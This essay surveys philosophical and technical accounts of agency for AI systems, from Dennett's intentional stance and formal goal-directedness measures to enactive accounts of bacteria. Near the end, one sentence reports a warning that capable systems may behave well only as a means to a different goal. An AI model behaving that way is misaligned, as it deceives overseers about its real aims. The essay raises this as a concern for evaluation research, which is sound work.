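# What makes an AI system an agent, beyond autonomy and goal-directedness

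## What counts as an agent, and why two conditions are not enough

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely undergo events or pass them on, and an agent is anything that has this capacity. In artificial intelligence (AI), the word "agent" usually refers to a computer system that works towards a goal without a person directing each step. A coding agent, for example, takes an instruction such as "fix this bug", reads the program, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Two properties cover most of that description. Autonomy, in engineering, means operating without step-by-step human control, and goal-directedness means behaving in ways that tend towards some outcome and adjusting when obstacles arise. Many philosophers, biologists and cognitive scientists hold that agency requires more than these two properties, though they disagree about what else it requires. Their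 disagreement bears on whether today's AI agents ever act on goals of their own or only on goals that people gave them.

The word "agent" carried few philosophical assumptions when it entered computer science. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces its first indexed appearance in AI to a 1973 paper in which Carl Hewitt and colleagues described a unit of computation as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". A unit can follow a script on cue without having purposes. About twenty years later, when agents had become a fashionable research topic, Hewitt remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers much as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed mainstream AI researchers.

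### A weak notion and a strong one

Hewitt's remark comes down to us through Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey that tried to tidy the field up by separating two uses of the word. In the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- Autonomy: it runs without direct intervention by people and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
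- Social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people.
- Reactivity: it perceives its surroundings and responds in good time to changes in them.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, and does not only respond.

Wooldridge and Jennings thought this notion relatively uncontentious, which makes sense because an ordinary background process on a computer can have all four properties. They quote Genesereth and Ketchpel, for whom agents "can be as simple as subroutines", which are pieces of code that a larger program calls when needed.

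The strong notion keeps the four properties and adds concepts that people normally reserve for humans: knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and for some researchers emotion. Wooldridge and Jennings state this requirement loosely, since a system can be "either conceptualised or implemented" in such terms, and the two are very different. A programmer who finds it handy to say that a scheduler "believes" the printer is busy is conceptualising it that way. Implementing belief means giving the scheduler an explicit store of beliefs that it consults before acting.

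According to Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, only the weak notion of agency survived, and AI researchers who inherited it concentrated on two parts, autonomy and goal-directedness. They want to replace the weak notion with three criteria: intentionality, rationality and explainability.

Current definitions reflect the conditions of autonomy and goal-directedness. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition and compare those of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LLMs, or large language models, are the text-producing models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In Anthropic's definition, "own" applies to the method, not the objective. *Can we create a clear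 understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the intergovernmental OECD, likewise requires a degree of autonomy, the use of tools and specific goals. None of the three definitions mentions belief, intention or obligation.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, uses a more demanding version. It required products to show autonomy, complex goals, direct effects on their environment and generality across tasks. In practice this meant, among other things, making at least three tool calls (a model's requests to run an outside program) in a row without help, and being able to write to a computer as well as read from it. The Index explains in a footnote that "autonomy" here means automation without a human in the loop "rather than independent volition", and that words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand. Bent similarly coins "agenticness"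 for the measurable properties and leaves the term "agency" to philosophers.

This seems reasonable for a catalogue. But it means that an engineer who calls a product an agent usually hasn't taken a position on whether the product has purposes, even if readers infer that it does.

### From language model to language agent

Nearly all the products in that catalogue run on one of three families of language model (GPT, Claude or Gemini). A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages in developing one. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, the network processes an enormous body of text. It essentially learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm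 adjusts the weights when a prediction is wrong. Post-training then shapes what the model tends to produce. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

The finished model maps a prompt to a response and stops. To turn it into a language agent, developers wrap it in more software, called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model instructions and a list of tools, runs the commands the model writes, feeds the results back in as the next input, and repeats. It may also store notes from earlier steps. This loop allows the model to edit files or send emails by writing text. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, breaks such an agent into four parts: a goal specification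 G, a policy generator Π that works out what to do while the agent is running, a memory M, and an interface E to the environment. A language model by itself doesn't meet this definition, since it has no M and pursues no G from one exchange to the next. Foster writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal", although in Foster's architecture a human principal supplies the goals.

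### What autonomy and goal-directedness leave open

Suppose a system does have both properties. At least three things remain unsettled.

Very simple devices can meet both conditions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) discusses a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room as it moves around, periodically checks the dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. It needs no supervision, and its behaviour tends towards a clean floor. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny it "some title to being an agent", so long as one keeps its limits in view. They prefer to think of agency as a profile across several capacities, including representation, planning and learning, on which the vacuum cleaner scores low. Their position is consistent, but people who ask whether an AI system is really an agent are presumably asking about something a vacuum cleaner doesn't have.

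The two conditions also leave open where a goal comes from. A driverless taxi and a commuter in her own car both travel to the station unsupervised, and both find another route when a road is closed. But the commuter chose her destination, while a passenger entered the taxi's. Chai and Railton write that people mostly specify the goals of current AI systems from outside, and that the systems are free to form subgoals and carry out plans. Bent's minimum requirements for an agent allow goals "whether externally specified or internally generated", so both the taxi and the commuter meet them.

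It is also unclear whether the agent is the model, the model with its scaffolding, or the whole deployment, including the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user by default to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Turning on automatic approval makes the system more autonomous without changing the model. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is a property of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product's design shape together. The OECD draws the boundary even wider, reserving "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents working on one objective.

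Clémence Bergerot, a doctoral researcher who works on reinforcement learning, has proposed the boundary between agent and environment as a separate criterion of agency. She thinks reinforcement learning meets this criterion only in a limited way, because the system's architecture fixes the boundary in advance. Facal (2026) reports her view in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the record of a symposium that the research consortium IVADO held in May 2026.

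### The standard theory of action

On the standard philosophical account, an action differs from other events in that the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. This account owes most to Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

A woman comes home and switches on the light. She wants to see and believes that pressing the switch will let her, and this desire and belief together cause her hand to move. Unknown to her, the light also alerts a burglar. In Davidson's view, this is one event under two descriptions. It is intentional as "switching on the light" and unintentional as "alerting the burglar", and it counts as her action because it is intentional under at least one description. If she had stumbled and hit the switch with her shoulder, the event would not be intentional under any description, and the light's coming on would be something that happened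 to her.

In this account, the belief and desire make the movement reasonable from the woman's point of view, and they also cause it. Davidson insisted on causation because a person can have a good reason for doing something and do it, but for a different reason. He thought the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action.

The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber. A man holding another man on a rope intends to let go, to rid himself of the weight and danger. The intention so unnerves him that his grip loosens. The right mental state has caused the right movement, but he has not acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls such cases the most serious and persistent problem for the theory.

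Some philosophers also think the theory captures too little of what people do at their best, such as reflecting on their own desires and disowning some of them. Others think it demands too much. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds. A common response is to treat the theory as an account of intentional agency only, with simpler kinds of agency below it and more reflective kinds above. At the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo similarly separated minimal, intentional and rational agency, and advised people to stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents.

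This theory helps somewhat with the vacuum cleaner, the taxi and Claude Code. A vacuum cleaner without beliefs and desires is not an agent; the agent is whichever thing has the beliefs and desires that cause the action. The taxi is harder to classify because the theory requires that a desire cause the action but doesn't address how the desire arose.

### Three distinctions

Even the verdict on the vacuum cleaner depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett think it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and goals to a system if doing so predicts its behaviour well. Dennett named this way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance". Realists think the system must also have internal states that represent the world and the outcome it is after. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham gave the example of a light switch, which can be coherently described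 as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. His only complaint was that this description "does not buy us anything", since we have a simpler mechanical explanation. Wooldridge and Jennings built on this point by counting as agents those systems whose simplest consistent description needs beliefs and desires. A realist will reply that our convenience is the wrong test, because making a switch more complicated does not make it an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an instrumentalist faces no obvious obstacle to attributing intentional agency to AI systems, while for a realist it is far from obvious whether they have it.

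We also need to distinguish final goals from subgoals. A system pursues a subgoal only because it helps to reach another goal, and a final goal is where that chain ends. If someone tells an agent to make money, one of Staufer and colleagues' examples of a high-level objective, then opening a shop, finding a supplier and writing the advertisements are all subgoals. Language agents produce many subgoals. Foster expects them to "pursue subgoals never specified" by anyone, and sees an open design problem in deciding which constraints a subgoal should inherit from the goal above it. Surprising behaviour is therefore weak evidence by itself about an agent's purposes, because the agent may be doing something nobody requested or foresaw solely to achieve a goal it was given.

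A goal is a system's own if its status as a goal does not come from what a designer or user wants. The distinction between given goals and own goals therefore does not depend simply on whether people stated the goal or the system came up with it. Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a bug and starts installing a missing software library. It came up with that subgoal itself, but installing the library is worth pursuing only because the user wants the bug fixed. A human courier is in the reverse position. Her employer gave her the goal of delivering a parcel to a particular address, but she pursues it to earn wages, which she wants for her own reasons.

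At the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre said that AI agents lack this last element. They interact and adapt, but people assign their goals, whereas agency in the philosophical sense involves pursuing one's own ends. Sebo warned there against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, since biology and upbringing shape humans from outside too. An outside cause therefore can't be enough to disqualify a goal. If it were, nobody would have goals of their own, yet a thirsty person's wish to drink is surely hers, even though it comes from evolution.

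## The thermostat and goals that are only descriptions

The question of whose goal a system pursues makes sense only if the system has a goal, and the thermostat is the standard example of a device that may not have one. A basic thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setpoint, the temperature someone chose on the dial. It switches the boiler on when the room is colder than the setpoint and off when the room is warm enough. Like the robot vacuum cleaner, it easily meets the engineering conditions of autonomy and goal-directedness. People naturally say that it "wants" the room to be at 20°C, but it is hard to tell when such a remark is literally true of the device and when it is only a handy way of talking about a switch.

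### Dennett's intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we work from what it is made of and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designers intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

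The intentional stance is a powerful way to predict what people will do. Dennett imagines someone overhearing one side of a phone call, in which a woman learns that her partner is bringing the boss to dinner and asks for a bottle of wine. The listener can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A physicist who tracked particles would need an enormous amount of calculation to make the same prediction. Dennett counts anything whose behaviour the stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" as a believer in the full sense.

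Dennett himself raises the objection that this looks far too generous. If we suppose that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, the intentional stance correctly predicts that it will not move. He answers that the stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

But an engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need the intentional stance for it, just as we don't need it for the lectern, while a householder may find it useful. It would be odd if the thermostat had beliefs for one of them and not for the other. The same problem arises for people, because a sufficiently clever Martian could understand us without the intentional stance. Dennett replies that the Martian would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors through countless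 different finger movements and spoken words, and the market will respond to all of them in the same way. Only a description in terms of beliefs and desires picks out what those actions share. In Dennett's view, we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

A thermostat shows very little of this sort of pattern, and Dennett calls it a "degenerate" case. He grants it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, then takes most of them back because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With different attachments, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But engineers could give it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to infer cold from "Winnipeg in December", and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition would reduce the number of other jobs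 the device could do unaltered, until in practice only one reading of its internal states fit. Dennett therefore holds that thermostats and people differ in degree.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees that having goals is a matter of degree but thinks some things have none at all. His "unity condition" allows us to attribute goals only where doing so unifies behaviour that no single mechanical description covers. An animal looking for food does many different things in response to many different sights and smells, and these episodes have in common only that the animal does something likely to get it fed. A sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical doesn't meet the condition, because one kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement and "it wants food" adds nothing to that description. The thermostat doesn't meet it either,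 since "on below the setpoint, off above it" covers everything it does.

### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by a goal that its outputs mostly serve. An observer records the system's inputs and outputs, works out how probable each kind of model makes the outputs, and applies Bayes' rule. Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of model equal prior probability, so that

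$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability that the goal models, taken as a weighted average, give to the observed outputs, and $M_d$ is the same quantity for the input-output models.

In this example, whose numbers are invented, an observer watches a thermostat set to 20°C and considers two models. The rule model is "on below 20, off otherwise". The goal model is "do whatever keeps the room closest to 20 over the next hour". Each has a prior of 0.5 and allows a 5% chance of a wrong action at every reading. Over ten ordinary readings, the two models predict the same actions, and the thermostat performs them all. Both models give this record a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the posterior probability of the goal model is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.60) = 0.5. More readings of this kind would not change that probability.

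At the next reading the room is at 19°C, and strong sun is about to warm it well past 20. The goal model predicts "off" and the rule model predicts "on". The thermostat switches on. That action had a probability of 0.05 under the goal model and 0.95 under the rule model, so the posterior probability of the goal model falls to 0.05.

An observer can still rescue the goal model by supposing that the thermostat wants 20°C but doesn't know about the sun. Orseau and colleagues permit this because they allow an agent to have an imperfect model of its environment. The revised goal model predicts the thermostat as well as the rule does, so only simplicity can separate the two. In the ideal version of the method, each extra bit in a model's description halves the model's weight. But the thermostat's rule and its goal are about equally short, so Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the "knife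 edge" between device and agent.

They tried the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each goal model assumed that the triangle was trying to reach a balloon of a particular colour. The input-output models assumed that each move was a reaction to the square ahead and the previous move. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each kind of model assigned to a path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

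| Path | Input-output models | Goal models | Better described as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to one balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another; goal models with one fixed goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| The same path; goal models that can switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |

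The last two rows show opposite verdicts on the same path, and they differ only in whether the observer allowed for a change of goal. The wall-follower's result also depends on which goals the observer considered. All four were balloons, so the comparison included no model with the goal of avoiding walls, though someone might attribute that goal to it. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

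Their method does explain why people can still describe a purely reactive system as having goals. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose strong moves from the current position without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network's behavior than a rule that reproduced its moves, which would be an enormous list of weights.

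### Changing what the heater does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a method of this kind considers only what a system actually does, so it can attribute a goal to something that serves it only by accident. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop anything. They add that a goal can't shorten the description of a system that has only a few possible behaviours, since that description is very short already.

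They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse should go right. If experimenters change the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, and let it learn this over many trials, it will start choosing left to land on the right. To represent this, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable in a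 causal model with a "mechanism", which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The experimenters alter one mechanism (the ice) and see whether another (the mouse's policy) changes in response. If it does, and if the response disappears once the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, the choice is a decision and the mouse is an agent.

For a thermostat, the procedure goes like this:

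1. The variables are the temperature reading, the switch and the resulting room temperature. The mechanism behind the switch is the thermostat's rule, and the mechanism behind the room temperature includes the heater.
2. Someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room when it is on.
3. The rule stays as it was. In a cold room the thermostat turns the unit on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the unit on. Its policy has not adapted, so the thermostat is not an agent.
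4. Now add the designers to the model, and let them know about the cooling unit before they start work. They would design a different rule. The policy now responds to the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

Steps 3 and 4 are consistent because they concern different systems. The system in step 4 includes the designers, and they are the part that adapts. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally does not, because its weights no longer change. (AlphaGo's network, used without further training, would therefore seem not to count as an agent, even though it is very natural to take the intentional stance toward it.) They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness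 from whatever created them. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set aside how a machine was created and look for a consistent way to interpret its internal states as beliefs about a decision problem.

Kenton and colleagues can also separate final goals from subgoals. If the experimenters make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered to it only as a means. The same test works on the thermostat and its designers. Suppose the model includes the comfort of the people in the room. If comfort stopped depending on temperature, the designers would presumably no longer care what the heater did, so temperature is a subgoal and comfort is the final goal. But if the modeller leaves comfort out, temperature becomes the final goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what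 counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables are in the model.

### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no verdict with a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Following Dennett, they count a system as goal-directed towards something to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is pursuing that thing.

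An analyst starts with a decision and a utility function $U$, which scores outcomes by how well they meet the supposed goal. Agents may be good or bad at reaching their goals. So for every average score that a policy could attain, the analyst constructs the policy that attains exactly that score and is otherwise as random as possible. ("Entropy" is the measure of randomness, and maximising it avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success.) The analyst then picks the policy in this family that best predicts the system's real choices, and compares it with blind guessing:

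$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}\in\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi^{\text{maxent}}(D\mid\mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}$ is the family of maximally random policies. The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information each decision depends on, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the system's actual behavior. The first logarithm measures how well the goal hypothesis predicts a choice, and the second measures how well guessing predicts it.

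If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction of its moves has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random between two directions. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

The same calculation applies to a thermostat that chooses between on and off. $U$ is +1 when the room moves towards the setpoint and −1 when it moves away. A thermostat that always chooses correctly scores 0.69 per decision, and one that is wrong 5% of the time scores about 0.49. Both score higher than the mouse that goes the right way four times out of five.

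This result is reasonable given that MEG compares the goal hypothesis with chance, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with a rule. MEG therefore doesn't show whether a goal is more than a description. The rule "on below 20" would predict the thermostat just as well as its supposed goal, but that doesn't affect the score. The direction of success doesn't affect it either. A thermostat with reversed wiring, which heats a warm room and lets a cold one cool, also scores 0.69, because MEG registers any systematic effect on the utility. MacDermott and colleagues point out this property and suggest a minus sign for anyone who wants to distinguish the two cases. A thermostat disconnected from the boiler scores zero, since MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect.

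Another of their theorems shows that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as the score for the distant one. A thermostat that affects comfort only through temperature therefore scores at least as high for temperature as for comfort. MacDermott and colleagues call the nearer outcome a "pseudo-terminal" goal, because in this situation pursuing something as a means looks the same as pursuing it for its own sake.

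They also ran the measure on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. With one goal square, the best policy scored 37.8 when measured against the true reward function. With three, it scored 16.8, because more policies succeed at the easier task, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. But when the algorithm searched for the utility function that best fit the agent's behavior, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it appeared to have a narrower goal than the reward function specified.

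### Requiring a model of outcomes

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a position paper from IBM Research, build on Kenton and colleagues' definition but add a condition about what the system represents. A system has "functional agency" if it meets three conditions:

- Action generation: it can produce actions, based on information from its environment, that tend towards some objective.
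- Outcome model: it can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
- Adaptation: when that relationship changes, it can adjust its behaviour so that it keeps up or improves its performance.

Each condition can be met to a different degree. Miehling and colleagues rate the thermostat's action generation as "reactive", the lowest level, because it responds only to the current temperature. They rate it "none" on the other two conditions because the relationship between heating and temperature is implicit in its design and its thresholds are fixed. They therefore exclude the thermostat but include an autonomous car, because the car models how steering and braking change its position and speed, and adapts to road conditions.

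These ratings are judgements about familiar designs, and the outcome model is the condition that makes the account depend on more than behaviour. Dennett's enriched thermostat would probably pass. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also puts the ordinary thermostat below the minimum for agenthood, calling it a "delegated system" because it compares the temperature with the setpoint but does not assess whether a difference matters.

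### How much depends on the observer

The behavioural methods are appealing in practice because an investigator can apply them without understanding a system's internals. Orseau and colleagues need only a record of inputs and outputs, but Kenton and colleagues have to intervene on the system's surroundings, and MacDermott and colleagues have to run different policies in its environment.

It is also hard to identify a system's goal by looking at its internals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large models, because the networks were simple and the classifier saw only raw weights, but it fits their point that very different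 internals can serve the same goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score shows only how well a system fits the framework an observer brings to it. One reason they give is that goals have no natural level of detail. For example, a mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. The thermostat has the same problem. It keeps its sensor at 20°C, and in ordinary conditions that keeps the room at about 20°C too, so both goals predict the same behaviour. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the two goals predict different behaviour, and the thermostat leaves the boiler off while the room goes cold. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also allows many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the point to any reasonable definition of agency.

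This seems less damaging to Dennett than it first appears, because two observers who agree on the variables and the rival models will calculate the same number, which is roughly the objectivity he claimed for the intentional stance. It is a bigger problem for inferring a real goal from a good score. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes that inference for AI systems, arguing that if describing them as agents is useful, and perhaps indispensable, that is good evidence that they really are intentional agents. The argument has some force for AlphaGo, where the rival description is a huge list of numbers, but almost none for the thermostat, where the rival description fits on one line.

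*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as systems become more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of their goals, because a system may behave well as a means to a different goal.

Even a perfect prediction of a system's behavior would not show whose goal the system was pursuing. A tenant who works her heater by hand, keeping the room at 17°C to save money, could leave exactly the same record of temperatures and switchings as a thermostat that her landlord had set to 17°C. Now suppose a thermostat's owner turns the dial from 20°C to 17°C every evening. To an observer who can't see the dial and uses the goal-switching model of Orseau and colleagues, the thermostat looks like an agent that changes its own goal. MacDermott and colleagues advise including the instruction among the target variables when a system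 takes instructions, so the setpoint becomes one more input. Miehling and colleagues state that functional agency is autonomy in means, and that generating one's own ends is a stronger condition.

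## The bacterium and the norms of a system that maintains itself

The owner of a thermostat sets its temperature, and the thermostat loses nothing if the room goes cold. But nobody gave *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, the task of finding sugar, and a cell that finds no food eventually dies. Researchers in the enactive tradition, who explain minds starting from how living things keep themselves going, think these two facts about the bacterium are connected. In their view, a system that has to keep producing itself really has goals, and isn't just described that way by an observer, because some things are good or bad for the system itself.

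*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward for about a second. When some of them reverse, the bundle separates, and the cell tumbles briefly and ends up pointing in a random direction. Receptors on its surface drive a chemical signal that reflects whether the sugar concentration has risen or fallen over the last few seconds. If it has risen, the flagella reverse less often, so runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it. The cell therefore drifts up the gradient without steering, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

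Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* (2009) that the bacterium has no access to the shape of the gradient or to its own position. It senses only a single intensity that rises and falls as its flagella turn. Judged by behaviour alone, it is not much more of an agent than a thermostat. They call it an agent because of how it is organised.

### Three conditions on agency

Barandiaran and colleagues start by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in some environment. They hope nobody will dispute this description, and they derive three conditions from it: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

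Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings, rather than being marked off by an observer. We might agree to call a table, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but only our use of them makes them a unit. Barandiaran and colleagues think most robots are units in much the same way, because someone attached the parts and finds the whole useful. A bacterium's metabolism, the network of chemical reactions inside it, produces the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients close enough for the reactions to continue. Its unity therefore doesn't depend on anyone's interest. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom they quote, described this kind of identity as "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

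Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of its interaction with the surroundings, which is surprisingly hard to define. We can't require the system to supply the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still flying somewhere. Measuring statistical influence doesn't work well either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it go through nearly the same motion, and gravity dominates both. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation. An agent modulates the interaction, which means that at certain times it changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other:

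$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E)\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E)\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions on their interaction. The equations for $S$ and $E$ are symmetrical, since the change in each depends on both. The equation for $p$ breaks the symmetry because, during an interval $T$, the system's own state changes $p$, which is one of the conditions in $Q$. The diver changes $p$ when her legs push her off the edge, after which she falls under gravity. For the bacterium, the obvious candidate for $p$ is how often its flagella reverse.

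Normativity means that the system regulates the interaction by norms, so it can succeed or fail. A bacterium can fail to find sugar, unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and her tremor comes from her own body, yet we don't count the tremor as something she does, because she isn't trying to meet any standard with it.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

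| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium performing metabolism-dependent chemotaxis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

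The full definition makes a system an agent "for a particular coupling" with its environment, so the kitten can fail the test while its mother warms it and pass a minute later when it chases a piece of string. A thermostat presumably never passes, because its parts don't make or repair each other and its norm comes from whoever set the dial. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency. This rule would also seem to exclude much of machine learning.

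### How survival could make things good or bad

The argument from self-maintenance to norms starts with the cell's processes, each of which depends on others in the cell and would run down without them. The network therefore lasts only if certain things keep happening, such as sugar coming in and waste going out. So some events help the cell continue and others don't, and this difference exists whether or not anyone observes it. Enactive researchers call such a network "autonomous", which is a much stronger claim than the engineer's, that a machine runs without supervision. They also call it "precarious" because it would fall apart if it stopped working.

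Someone might object that a candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and it goes out when the wax runs out, yet it seems odd to say that wax is good for the flame. An enactive researcher can accept some of the comparison and still deny that the flame is an agent, because it doesn't change what it does when wax runs low, as the bacterium does when sugar runs low. But this answer implies that precariousness alone is a rather weak reason to call things good or bad for a system, and that such judgements depend heavily on regulation.

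Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, therefore separate the processes that make something good or bad for a system from the behaviour that responds to it. They simulated a minimal metabolism coupled to a mechanism that climbs chemical gradients. In one range of conditions, the metabolism keeps going. In another, which they call the precarious region, it still runs but will die unless its surroundings improve. For any point in the precarious region, we can calculate what change in the surroundings would bring the system back to safety. Behaviour follows the norm to the extent that it tends to produce that change. This account explains how a cell can be doing badly without being dead, which a division between survival and death can't explain.

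It also helps explain the qualification "metabolism-dependent" in the table. In that kind of chemotaxis, the state of the cell's metabolism affects how the cell swims. But much of the chemotaxis of *E. coli* doesn't work that way. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that the bacteria also swim towards some chemicals they can barely metabolise, because those chemicals fit the receptors for nutrients. This swimming mechanism looks a lot like a thermostat inside a living thing. It technically meets the definition if it usually helps to maintain the cell. But Barandiaran and colleagues also want the system as a whole to do the regulating, rather than a subsystem with a fixed rule, and they don't settle how to treat reflexes that operate independently of the rest of the organism. *E. coli* may therefore be a less clear case than the bacterium in their table.

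If the account is right, the goal the bacterium pursues is its own. Drug companies grow genetically modified *E. coli* to make human insulin, and they want the cells to feed and multiply. Sugar would still be good for those cells if the companies went bankrupt and everyone forgot about them. The companies' goal and the cells' goal coincide, but each would still be a goal without the other.

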